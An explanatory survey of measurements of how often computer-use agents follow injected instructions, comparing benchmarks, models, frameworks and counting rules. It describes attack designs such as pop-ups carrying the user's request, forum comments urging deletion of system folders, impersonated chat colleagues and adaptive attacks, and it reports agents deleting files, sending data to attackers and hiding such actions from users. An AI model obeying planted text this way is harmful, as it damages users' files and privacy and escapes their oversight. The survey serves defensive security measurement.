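# How Often Computer-Use Agents Carry Out Injected Instructions: Comparisons Across Models and Agent Frameworks

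## What an injected action is and how its rate is counted

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer on someone's behalf. It looks at screenshots, moves the mouse, types, and in many set-ups runs commands in a terminal. Anthropic has offered this ability with its Claude models since 2024, and OpenAI released a similar agent, Operator, in January 2025. People use these agents to fill in forms, book things and install software. Strangers wrote much of what the agent reads, and they can include instructions meant for it. If the agent follows them, it takes an *injected action*, one that the user never asked for. Researchers' measurements of how often this happens range from below 1% to above 80%, in one case for the same model, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they count.

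### The loop and the planted text

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot and reasons in text about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account. It then clicks, scrolls or types and receives a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model determines that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

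A computer-use model acts through a separate program. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes a setup in which Claude returns a request, such as a left click at given coordinates, and the program carries it out on a virtual machine and sends back the result. One response can hold several requests, which the program runs in order, so Anthropic advises developers who want a human to approve risky actions to place the check before each action, not just once per response. OpenAI now recommends going further with its GPT-6 Astra model and letting it write short scripts that operate the interface, in which case a single step may contain a whole series of actions.

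*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agent hijacking to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as one input. A programmer can force a database to treat a customer's name as data, whatever characters it contains. But language models work directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data, according to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), so they have to infer from wording and context which sentences to obey. Developers train their models to do this well, and Anthropic also runs classifiers over the screenshots, but its documentation still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it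 finds in content even when they conflict with the user's.

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a small software package by following the advice in a forum post. Someone has added a comment there, written like ordinary technical advice, telling readers to delete a system folder that conflicts with the new version and then giving the correct installation command. An agent that deletes the folder and then installs the package has carried out an injected action, and the user may not notice because the package works. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains 864 tests built around situations like this one, set in a forum, a chat service and a store of shared documents. The attacker in these tests can write only where an ordinary user of the site could, and has to guess the user's request from the topic of the page. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*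 because the attacker reaches the agent only through text left where the agent will come across it.

### Model and framework

The software around the model is its framework, also called a scaffold or harness. Anthropic defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, managing the model's tool requests and returning results. The framework sets the standing instructions, whether the model sees only a screenshot or also a text listing of the buttons and fields, which actions it may take, how many steps it gets, and any checks along the way. A hijacking rate therefore applies to a model in a particular framework, and a model name alone, such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet", does not fully identify what was tested.

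Liao and colleagues sort agents into two classes. An adapted agent is a general model, such as GPT-4o, that operates a computer through a generic framework. They used the framework from OSWorld, a test environment for desktop tasks, and the model writes short Python commands to control the mouse and keyboard. A specialised agent, such as Operator or Claude computer use, is a model trained for computer use or one that runs with its developer's own computer-use tools.

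The distinction between adapted and specialised agents is not clean, because OSWorld could not run the specialised agents' own action formats and the researchers had GPT-4o translate them into Python. Every agent got ten steps in the main test. An adapted agent could combine several actions in one step, while a specialised agent tended to use a step for each click. Operator also used steps to ask for confirmation. Liao and colleagues think this explains why specialised agents finished the user's own task less often under attack. The step limit presumably cut some attacks short as well.

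### What counts as one test

The *attack success rate* is the share of tests in which the agent completed the injected action. The *attempt rate* is the share in which it began to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it succeeded. The two can differ widely. When Liao and colleagues showed the same injected text to seven agent set-ups, GPT-4o tried to send a file to the attacker in 88% of the forum tests with that aim but never succeeded. Its 0% success rate here reflects a lack of skill, and a more capable model that was just as easily misled would complete the action far more often. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise note that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked.

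The term "share of tests" does not specify what counts as one test. Liao and colleagues ran each test three times and published the results under three counting rules.

| Agent | Attack worked in at least one of three runs | In at least two | In all three | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 7.57% | 1.08% | 0.12% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer-use tools | 42.93% | 32.49% | 21.58% | 32.3% |

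The last column is calculated from the other three. A test in which the attack worked twice is counted in the first two columns, and one in which it worked every time is counted in all three, so the sum of the three columns is the average number of successes per test, and a third of that is the rate per run. All eight figures are correct, but the choice of rule changes both each agent's rate and the size of the gap between agents. Claude's rate was about six times Operator's by the rule that Liao and colleagues use for their headline result, eleven times per run, and 180 times by the strictest rule.

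The gap is even wider when many people attack the same scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The rate per attempt is a starting point for estimating how many of a day's planted messages will get through, but judging whether a persistent attacker gets in at all requires the rate per scenario.

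### From one attempt to many

If an attack works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an agent gives in to 2% of attempts, an attacker who tries fifteen times has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^15). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. The number 392 comes from a published study of jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to comply with forbidden requests). That study used the best of 392 responses for its own method but only one response for a rival method, then reported success rates of 89% and 31% as evidence that its method was more effective.

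Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can go wrong in both directions.

The formula overestimates the rate when scenarios differ in difficulty, which they always do. Suppose the invented agent's 2% is an average over ten scenarios, one in which the attack works 20% of the time and nine in which it never works. Fifteen attempts at each will then break just under 10% of the scenarios, compared with the formula's 26%. When CAISI tried five injected tasks on an agent 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80%. The formula gives practically 100%, so the attack must have failed nearly every time on some of those tasks. The Claude agent in the table above was hijacked in 32.3% of runs. If those failures had been independent, it would have been hijacked at least once in 69% of tests and in all three runs in 3%. The actual figures were 43% and 22%,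 because much the same tests failed each time. In the contest, participants made roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate, that should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios instead of 13.

The formula underestimates the success rate when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Contest participants saw how the model responded, rewrote their text and tried again, and they reused tricks that had worked on other models. A fiftieth attempt made this way is more likely to succeed than the first. The success rate within *k* attempts can therefore be measured reliably only by making *k* attempts.

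An attack that succeeds once against an agent may not succeed again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A *fixed attack* is a text that researchers write beforehand and use unchanged on every agent. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies to little beyond that text, and a developer may have trained a newer model against similar text. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but remains weak against others.

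In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the injected text based on how the agent under test responds. CAISI compared existing attacks with adaptive ones on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the AgentDojo test suite, in which the agent handles email, calendars and files through text commands rather than a screen. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Attackers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on a random sample of the user tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time against the same model.

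This is why CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* values contests, particularly for models that already resist the known fixed attacks. Contests make comparisons less even, however, because the rate depends on the attackers' skill and effort as well as on the agent. As a compromise, Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes run several fixed attacks and count a success if any of them works. This approximates an attacker who picks the best attack for each task, but it also raises the rate for the same reason that extra attempts do.

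### Who decides that an attack worked

The simplest method is to run a script that inspects the machine afterwards, for example to check whether a folder is still there. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent reports that it booked the flight. Such a script is hard to fool, but it misses failed attempts. Liao and colleagues therefore measured their attempt rate by having a language model, GPT-4o, read the log of each run and judge whether the agent had pursued the attacker's goal.

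Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model to score the log because it would also read the planted text, and an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the scorer too.

Ordinary mistakes matter as well. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

reported rate = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × true failure rate),

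and give the case of two systems that attackers really do beat half the time. A scorer that is 80% accurate on both can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it errs in different directions. For agents that rarely give in, false positives do most of the damage. Imagine a scorer that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures. An agent with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of nearly 4%.

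The rate also depends on what researchers count as a success. In most of the contest's scenarios, the agent had to both take the harmful action and hide it in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about 53% of those attempts also passed the grading. Liao and colleagues count an attack as failed if Operator stops during the injected action to ask for approval, because they assume the user would refuse.

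### What has to match

Two models' rates can be compared only if the attack, task, framework and counting rule are the same. The counting rule includes the definition of success and the scoring method. If the model and three of these factors are the same, a difference in rates is evidence about the effect of the fourth.

Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate in the contest was 0.5%, carried out the injected action in 83% of tasks when Liao and colleagues had agents work through whole tasks from the start. The two tests differed in their attack texts, tasks, frameworks and counting methods. The contest's attackers wrote their own texts, most of which failed, whereas Liao and colleagues used prepared text. Their tasks were ones on which earlier agents had been hijacked most often. The contest mixed computer use with coding and other tool use, and the model's rate on computer use alone was 1.1%. Liao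 and colleagues' framework gave the agent a full desktop and up to 50 steps, while the contest's placed it in a conversation written in advance and let it respond once. The contest counted a success only if it included concealment and divided successes by all attempts, whereas Liao and colleagues divided theirs by the number of tasks.

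## The first comparisons, 2024 to mid-2025: pop-ups, mock websites and desktop tasks

The earliest comparisons suggested that more capable models also carried out attackers' instructions more often. The clearest case came from the AgentDojo tests of 2024, in which Debenedetti and colleagues gave ten models 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, to complete by calling functions, without a screen. They paired these tasks with attackers' goals to create 629 tests. Every model faced the same kind of attack, a planted message that posed as a note from the user and asked the model to do a different task first.

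| Model | User's tasks solved, no attack | Injected action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 0.95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% |

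The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns. The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders, and it rises to 0.97 without Claude 3 Opus. Debenedetti and colleagues call this a form of inverse scaling, in which better models do worse, and attribute it to the weak models' failures at the attacker's task.

That explanation works well for the models at the bottom of the table but poorly for those at the top. The four models that solved more than 60% of their tasks were all capable of carrying out the injected action, yet the attack succeeded against them 29%, 11%, 48% and 34% of the time, and these rates don't follow the order of their ability. Claude 3 Opus was almost as good as GPT-4o at the ordinary tasks but completed the injected action about a quarter as often. The reason is unclear, partly because the researchers had limited access to Opus and couldn't study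 it closely. The published rates also count only completed attacks, so readers can't tell from them whether Opus ignored the injected message or tried to obey it and failed.

The ranking also depends on a single wording of the attack, which the researchers chose because it had done well in early trials. That wording worked on GPT-4o 48% of the time, while three others worked only 4% to 6% of the time. When the attack addressed GPT-4o by another model's name, the success rate fell from 46% to 24%. The framework also differed slightly between models, because the two Claude Sonnets ran with an extra prompt, recommended by Anthropic, that had them reason before each function call.

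When GPT-4o had to choose the functions it would need before reading any untrusted content, the rate at which it carried out injected instructions fell from 48% to 7.5%. This change to the framework had about as much effect as replacing GPT-4o with a far weaker model. An agent that only has to summarise emails, for example, cannot then send one. The defence fails when the user's task requires the same functions the attacker needs, which was the case in 17% of the tests.

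Early evidence also suggested that a newer model could resist attacks better than its predecessor. CAISI found the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet significantly more robust than the earlier version against the known AgentDojo attacks. That advantage disappeared under adaptive attacks. Red teamers developed these attacks on office tasks, but they also succeeded in the travel, banking and chat settings.

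### Pop-ups and an attacker who can draw on the screen

Agents that worked from a screen carried out injected instructions much more often. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested five general-purpose models adapted as agents on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy tasks on the mock websites of VisualWebArena. The desktop tests used two frameworks. One gave the model a plain screenshot, and the other added numbered tags on the clickable items and a text list of what was on the screen. The web tests used only the tagged version.

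| Model | Desktop, plain screenshot | Desktop, tags and text | Web, tags and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 91.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% | 88.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100.0% | 95.3% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.0% | 94.8% | 76.8% |

The mean of these fifteen figures is 86%, the study's headline result. This is the share of steps with a pop-up on screen at which the agent clicked it, not the share of tasks. The test software ignored the click and could show a pop-up again in the next screenshot, so an agent could keep clicking until it ran out of steps. Many did, and on the desktop no agent finished more than 10% of the user's tasks under attack.

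At rates this high, counting by task gives much the same result as counting by step, but at low rates the results differ. In one later test, GPT-4 Turbo received a warning at every step and clicked pop-ups at only 10% of steps, yet it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks.

Ability made little difference to how often the models clicked the pop-ups, presumably because clicking a box takes almost no skill. With plain screenshots, they solved between 6% and 22% of the desktop tasks when there was no attack, and they clicked the pop-ups 80% to 100% of the time. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done much better than the June version on AgentDojo's old attacks, but it clicked nearly as often in all three columns, so that improvement did not carry over to pop-ups.

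Much of the 86% comes from the powers the researchers gave the attacker. The pop-up could occupy any free area of the screen and gave the agent the exact place to click. The attacker also knew the user's request, used a shortened version of it as the pop-up's heading, and could write the pop-up's entry in the text listing. Zhang and colleagues then removed some of these advantages one at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the web.

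| Version of the pop-up | Desktop, plain screenshot | Desktop, tags and text | Web, tags and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Heading guesses the request from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Heading is a fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| No exact place to click | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Box with no text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

On the websites, the attacks' success depended almost entirely on knowing what the user had asked for. On the desktop with plain screenshots, a virus warning worked almost as well as the user's request, but the agent needed coordinates to find the pop-up reliably. The 11% in that column is low because the agent had trouble locating the pop-up, not because it was cautious.

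Warnings in the agent's standing instructions had limited effect. Telling it to ignore pop-ups made practically no difference. A more specific warning, against obeying on-screen instructions to click, lowered the rate from 93% to 52% with plain screenshots and from 92% to 72% with tags, but did almost nothing on the web. The agents' written reasoning didn't always reveal the attack. In one case, the agent correctly planned to click the departure field on an airline's site, then clicked as the pop-up instructed.

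Zhang and colleagues list purchased advertising space, malicious scripts injected into a site, and clickable images in phishing messages as ways an attacker could reach an agent. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object that many earlier tests gave the attacker too much control. For example, someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's card number and doesn't need to hijack an agent. They add that studies using text drawn over a page do not explain how an attacker would get it onto a site that someone else runs. Advertising partly answers this objection, but an advertiser would seldom know the user's exact request, and the web rate without that knowledge was 8% or lower.

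### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

Evtimov and colleagues tested agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. They limited the attacker to what an ordinary user of those sites can do: open an issue, write a post or leave a comment. While the agent did a simple task for its user, such as commenting or upvoting, the attacker tried to use it to achieve one of 21 goals, including deleting the user's project, gaining ownership of it or changing the email address on the account. Each goal was paired with the two user tasks for its site and two ways of delivering the injection, so each agent faced 84 tests.

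A program checked the state of the site to see whether the agent had completed the injected action, and GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it had attempted to. The results below are for agents without an added warning about injections.

| Model | Framework and what the agent saw | Began the injected task | Finished it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | VisualWebArena, text listing | 34.5% | 2.4% |
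| GPT-4o-mini | Function calls, text listing | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena, text listing | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena, text and tagged screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| o1, instructions in system message | Function calls, text listing | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| o1, instructions in developer message | Function calls, text listing | 58.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Anthropic's computer-use software, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% |
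| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | Anthropic's computer-use software, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% |

Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between the last two columns "security through incompetence". To see where the attacks failed, they labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. After that it sometimes returned to the user's task, but it often clicked on irrelevant things while still pursuing the attacker's goal in its reasoning. Most of the attacker's goals required several correct actions in a row, which the agents could seldom manage.

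The protection that comes from an agent's unreliability can disappear quickly as the agent improves. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a six-step injected task about 12% of the time (0.7^6). If its reliability per step rises to 95%, it will complete the same task 74% of the time, even if it is no more willing to follow injected instructions.

The best evidence for the idea comes from o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. When its instructions were in the developer message, o1 began the injected task in 49 of the 84 tests, as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it finished the task in 13 tests and Claude in 5. It also solved 21% of ordinary tasks from the same two sites, the most of any agent Evtimov and colleagues measured, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2%.

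Without o1, though, the table offers little support, because every other agent finished between zero and five attacks, too few to rank them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished the most in that group despite solving only 2% of ordinary tasks, while GPT-4o, working from the text listing, solved 19% of those tasks and finished one attack. Claude's 2% also partly reflects Anthropic's software, which gave it a whole desktop, where it had to open the browser, log in and type the address before it could start. The other agents were already logged in, and their frameworks had a command for going straight to a page. What Evtimov and colleagues call an agent's capability therefore depends on both the model and its framework.

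The framework also affected how often an agent began the injected task. GPT-4o-mini did so 54% of the time in the function-calling framework, against 35% in the VisualWebArena framework. The function-calling framework should have made it harder to mislead, because it delivered web content in a type of message that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini and o1 to give the lowest priority. But it also let the model see some of its earlier observations, while the VisualWebArena framework showed it only the current page, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Adding a warning about injections cut GPT-4o's attempt rate with the text listing from 32% to 17%, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 54% to 50%.

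The design of the attack may partly explain why agents failed to finish injected tasks. For agents without a memory, Evtimov and colleagues placed the attacker's instructions inside a link, so that the instructions would remain visible in the page address after the agent clicked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began following the injected instructions in 81% of the tests with such links but never finished the task. When the instructions were in plain text, it began in only 26% of tests but finished in 7%. The researchers suspect that Claude, which read the address from a screenshot, could not always see the whole instruction. An attack tailored to Claude's framework might have got further.

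The attempt rates are less certain than the completion rates because GPT-4o judged attempts from the agents' reasoning, which often repeated the injected text and could have misled GPT-4o too.

In WASP, as with the pop-ups, attackers did worse when they didn't know the user's request. With the added warning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to follow the injected instructions 50% of the time when the attacker knew the request and 32% when the attacker didn't. For GPT-4o, the rates were 23% and 7%.

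*RiOSWorld* (2025), a test of risky behaviour by desktop agents, also found that agents failed to complete 65% of the risky goals they intended to pursue. That figure covers several kinds of hazard, including phishing emails and pop-ups, so it is not a rate for injected instructions alone. Text planted on the screen strongly influenced the agents, which tended to trust it unconditionally.

### Two predictions about better agents

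An attack succeeds when the agent begins the injected task and then finishes it, so

attack success rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that the agent finishes.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in WASP, this is roughly 54% × 7%, or just under 4%.

Evtimov and colleagues expected hijacking to become more dangerous as agents got better at using computers, unless developers added adequate protections. More capable agents would finish more of the tasks they start, including the attacker's. The results for AgentDojo's weaker models and for o1 fit this prediction.

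The rival prediction is that a more capable model will recognise planted instructions, so the attempt rate will fall. Claude 3 Opus's low rate in AgentDojo and the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resistance to old attacks may be early examples. Results from later models also offer some support. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten imitations of WASP's attacks and a different set of pop-ups on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and almost none worked. The 2024 pop-up results are evidence against the prediction, since the strongest models of that year clicked as readily as the rest.

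Both predictions can be right, in which case the success rate depends on which changes faster, the share of injected tasks a model begins or the share of those it finishes. If a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 90% of the injected tasks it began, its attempt rate would have to drop from 54% to 4% to keep the success rate the same. WASP includes only one pair of successive models from the same developer in the same framework. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began 49 injected tasks and finished 5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet began 45 and finished 3, a difference too small to support either prediction.

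## The same injected text shown to seven agent set-ups on one desktop

WASP's frameworks differed so much from model to model that its results could not separate a model's tendency to follow injections from its skill or a good starting position. RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues at Ohio State University, controlled more of these differences. Every agent used the same virtual Ubuntu desktop, was shown the same injected texts and started on the page that contained them. One model began fewer injected tasks than its predecessor but finished more of them.

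### The desktop, the tasks and the starting page

The desktop's browser opens copies of three sites: a forum like Reddit, a chat service like Slack and a file store like Google Drive. The agent reads advice on one of them and then acts on the computer itself, usually in a terminal. An injection on a web page can therefore damage the user's files. WASP could not test this because it stayed within websites.

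The researchers paired nine user tasks, three for each site, with 24 attacker goals. In one task the agent installs a package described in a forum post, in another it downloads a dataset by following a shared guide, and in a third it asks a colleague in the chat how to change the default text editor. Five of the attacker goals involve sending a file to the attacker, fourteen involve deleting, altering or locking files, and five involve overloading the machine or stopping a service. Each user request has a vague and a precise version, and each injection is written both in plain language and as code, which makes 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 tests. The published percentages correspond to 834 of them.

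All the injections are fixed and follow one template. Each opens with a call for attention, presents the attacker's step as required for the user's task, and ends with correct instructions for that task.

In early trials GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection. Counting those runs as failed attacks would have made poor navigation look like resistance, so the test software opens the page with prepared actions before the agent takes over. RedTeamCUA's main rates therefore apply only to agents that have already reached an injection, and don't measure how often a user's agent would be hijacked in practice. The rates fell by half or more when the researchers ran 50 of the tests from the beginning, without the prepared actions.

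Several other conditions favour the attacker. The attacker always guesses correctly what the user will ask for. The user has told the agent to take advice from the page, so the task already involves following a stranger's technical instructions. The agent's standing instructions include the computer's administrator password and permission to use it. The files the attacker names are always on the machine. Liao and colleagues defend this last choice by arguing that a script can only check for damage to a specific file, and that some of the names are common or belong to system folders found on every such computer.

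The ten-step limit, which the researchers set to save money, works against the attacker.

### Beginning and finishing the injected task

| Agent | Class | Began the injected task | Finished it | Share of begun tasks finished, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Adapted | 92.5% | 66.2% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Adapted | 64.3% | 41.4% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Specialised | 74.4% | 31.2% | 35% |
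| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Adapted | 59.0% | 39.3% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Specialised | 64.4% | 42.9% | 66% |
| Operator, user approval always given | Specialised | 47.8% | 30.9% | 60% |

The third and fourth columns count a test if the agent began or finished the injected task in at least one of three runs. The last column uses per-run averages because an agent may begin the task in one run and finish it in another. The seventh set-up, Operator with its checks working, finished the injected task in 7.6% of tests.

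GPT-4o, the most easily hijacked agent, was less capable than the two adapted Claude models. It completed the user's own task in 80% of tests under attack, while they completed it in 97% and 98%. In AgentDojo, stronger models were generally hijacked more often. Three adapted models are too few to establish the opposite trend, but GPT-4o's high rate clearly came from starting injected tasks more often, because the adapted Claude models finished nearly the same share of the injected tasks they started.

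The results for the two specialised Claude agents support both predictions about better models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began the injected task in 60% of runs and finished it in 35% of those, for an attack success rate of 21%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harder to mislead, beginning the task in 49% of runs, but it finished the task in 66% of those, which raised the attack success rate to 32%.

In the adapted framework, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no effect. The share of runs in which the agent began the injected task fell from 48% to 45%, the share in which it finished the task stayed the same, and the success rate fell from 31% to 29%. Whether 3.7 was easier to hijack than 3.5 therefore depends on the framework.

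### Adapted and specialised agents

With Anthropic's computer-use tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer of the injected tasks (31% against 41% without the tools), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed slightly more (43% against 39%). But both models attempted more of them with the tools, by ten percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so there is no sign that the tools made either model more cautious.

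The low attack success rate against the specialised Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably reflects the ten-step limit, which was tighter for agents that spend a step on each click. One of the attacker's goals is to open ten terminal windows, which takes all ten steps if each window takes one. Liao and colleagues had checked beforehand that every agent could finish the user's tasks within ten steps when there was no injection. Under attack, the specialised Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished only 77% of those tasks, against 97% for the adapted version, presumably because it had spent steps on the attacker's task.

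But the specialised Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 96% of the user's tasks under the same limit. Either it used its steps more efficiently than its predecessor, or something other than the limit reduced the number of tasks its predecessor finished. For example, GPT-4o could have introduced errors when it translated the specialised agents' actions. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

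The two classes of agent also had different standing instructions. The adapted agents were told to reply with a short reflection followed by code, to be quick and not to give up easily, and they could object only by declaring the task impossible. The specialised agents received a short list of practical notes, such as how to open a terminal. These instructions could account for some of the difference in attempt rates. Some could also come from how GPT-4o judged attempts, since it worked from each agent's raw output and the two classes produce different kinds of output.

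The five-point difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also less reliable than one from 834 independent tests would be, because the tests use only nine user tasks. The specialised version began more injected tasks than the adapted one on the forum and the file store, but slightly fewer in the chat (74% against 77%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was largest on the forum (73% against 53%) and close to zero in the chat.

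The contrast between GPT-4o and Operator is much larger, at 59 points (66.2% against 7.6%). Liao and colleagues attribute Operator's advantage specifically to its checks, but 35 of those points remain when the user approves everything Operator asks about. The remaining gap reflects a different model, a different framework and different standing instructions. Most of it comes from Operator's lower attempt rate, 48% against 92%, and not from failures to finish, so the step limit cannot be the main reason for it.

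### What the attacker wanted

The attacker's goal had little effect on how often the agents began the injected task but a very large effect on how often they finished it. The table combines the three sites and counts a test as begun or finished if the agent reached that point in any of its three runs.

| Agent | Send a file: began / finished | Delete, alter or lock files: began / finished | Overload the machine or stop a service: began / finished |
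|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adapted | 87% / 10% | 96% / 92% | 88% / 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adapted | 63% / 3% | 65% / 57% | 63% / 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specialised | 74% / 4% | 75% / 49% | 73% / 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adapted | 61% / 11% | 59% / 51% | 57% / 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, specialised | 62% / 9% | 65% / 57% | 65% / 38% |
| Operator, approval always given | 48% / 7% | 46% / 40% | 53% / 29% |

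Deleting a file takes one short command, but to send a file, an agent has to find it, read or copy its contents, return to the website and post or upload them, all within ten steps. Agents managed this only in the chat, where sending means typing a message, and never on the forum or the file store. Even in the chat, GPT-4o began the injected task in all the tests with this goal but finished it in 30%, and it completed the user's own task in only 12%.

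The agents tried to send files to an attacker nearly as often as they tried to delete them, so the low rates of completed file theft are weak evidence of safety.

The overall success rates also depend on the mix of goals, because 58% of the scored tests involve deleting, altering or locking files, and attacks succeed most often in those tests. If the three groups of goals counted equally, GPT-4o's rate would drop from 66% to 51% and the specialised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 43% to 35%.

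Among the goals that involve files, attacks succeeded most often on ordinary files, slightly less often on private files, and least often on system files. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise system files as critical. Changing a system file can also require administrator rights, which makes the task a little harder.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Invisible Ink Threats*, kept the starting page and the ten-step limit but replaced most of the destructive goals with milder ones. They ran their test set, II-Bench (444 tests), on seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the agent showed intent to carry out the injected instruction, so their rates are comparable to RedTeamCUA's attempt rates, not its success rates.

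In II-Bench, unlike in RedTeamCUA, the goal of the injection affected whether agents attempted it. Agents went along with injected downloads and installations in 63% of tests and with sending a file in 61%, but the rate was only about 31% for starring a code repository, subscribing to a post or opening an outside page. An unwanted installation looks natural when the user has asked the agent to install software, whereas starring a repository has no obvious connection with the task. RedTeamCUA's attempt rates may have been so even across goals because its template presented each one as a technical requirement.

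Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 75% of these social and navigational goals, while GPT-5.1 accepted about 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates of weaker models to incompetence, arguing that an agent has to understand the injected reasoning to be fooled by it. But they describe GPT-5.1 as a frontier model, and they counted intent whether or not the agent finished, so GPT-5.1's low rate cannot be due to an inability to complete the task.

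### Where the agent read it

All six set-ups in the RedTeamCUA tables above were hijacked most often in the chat. The first three rows below come from those tests. The other four come from *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen team's report on its computer-use model. The team ran the same test set on that model and three others, giving all four only screenshots and keyboard and mouse actions.

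| Agent | Forum | File store | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adapted | 64% | 60% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, specialised | 38% | 41% | 50% |
| Operator, approval always given | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3.7 | 35% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen-CUA | 15% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 37% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Liao and colleagues offer two reasons for the high rates in the chat. Agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and sending data fits the purpose of a messaging service. A simpler reason is the task design. In every chat task, the user names a colleague, describes him as an IT specialist and tells the agent to ask him for help. The attacker then answers as that colleague, so the advice appears to come from someone the user recommended.

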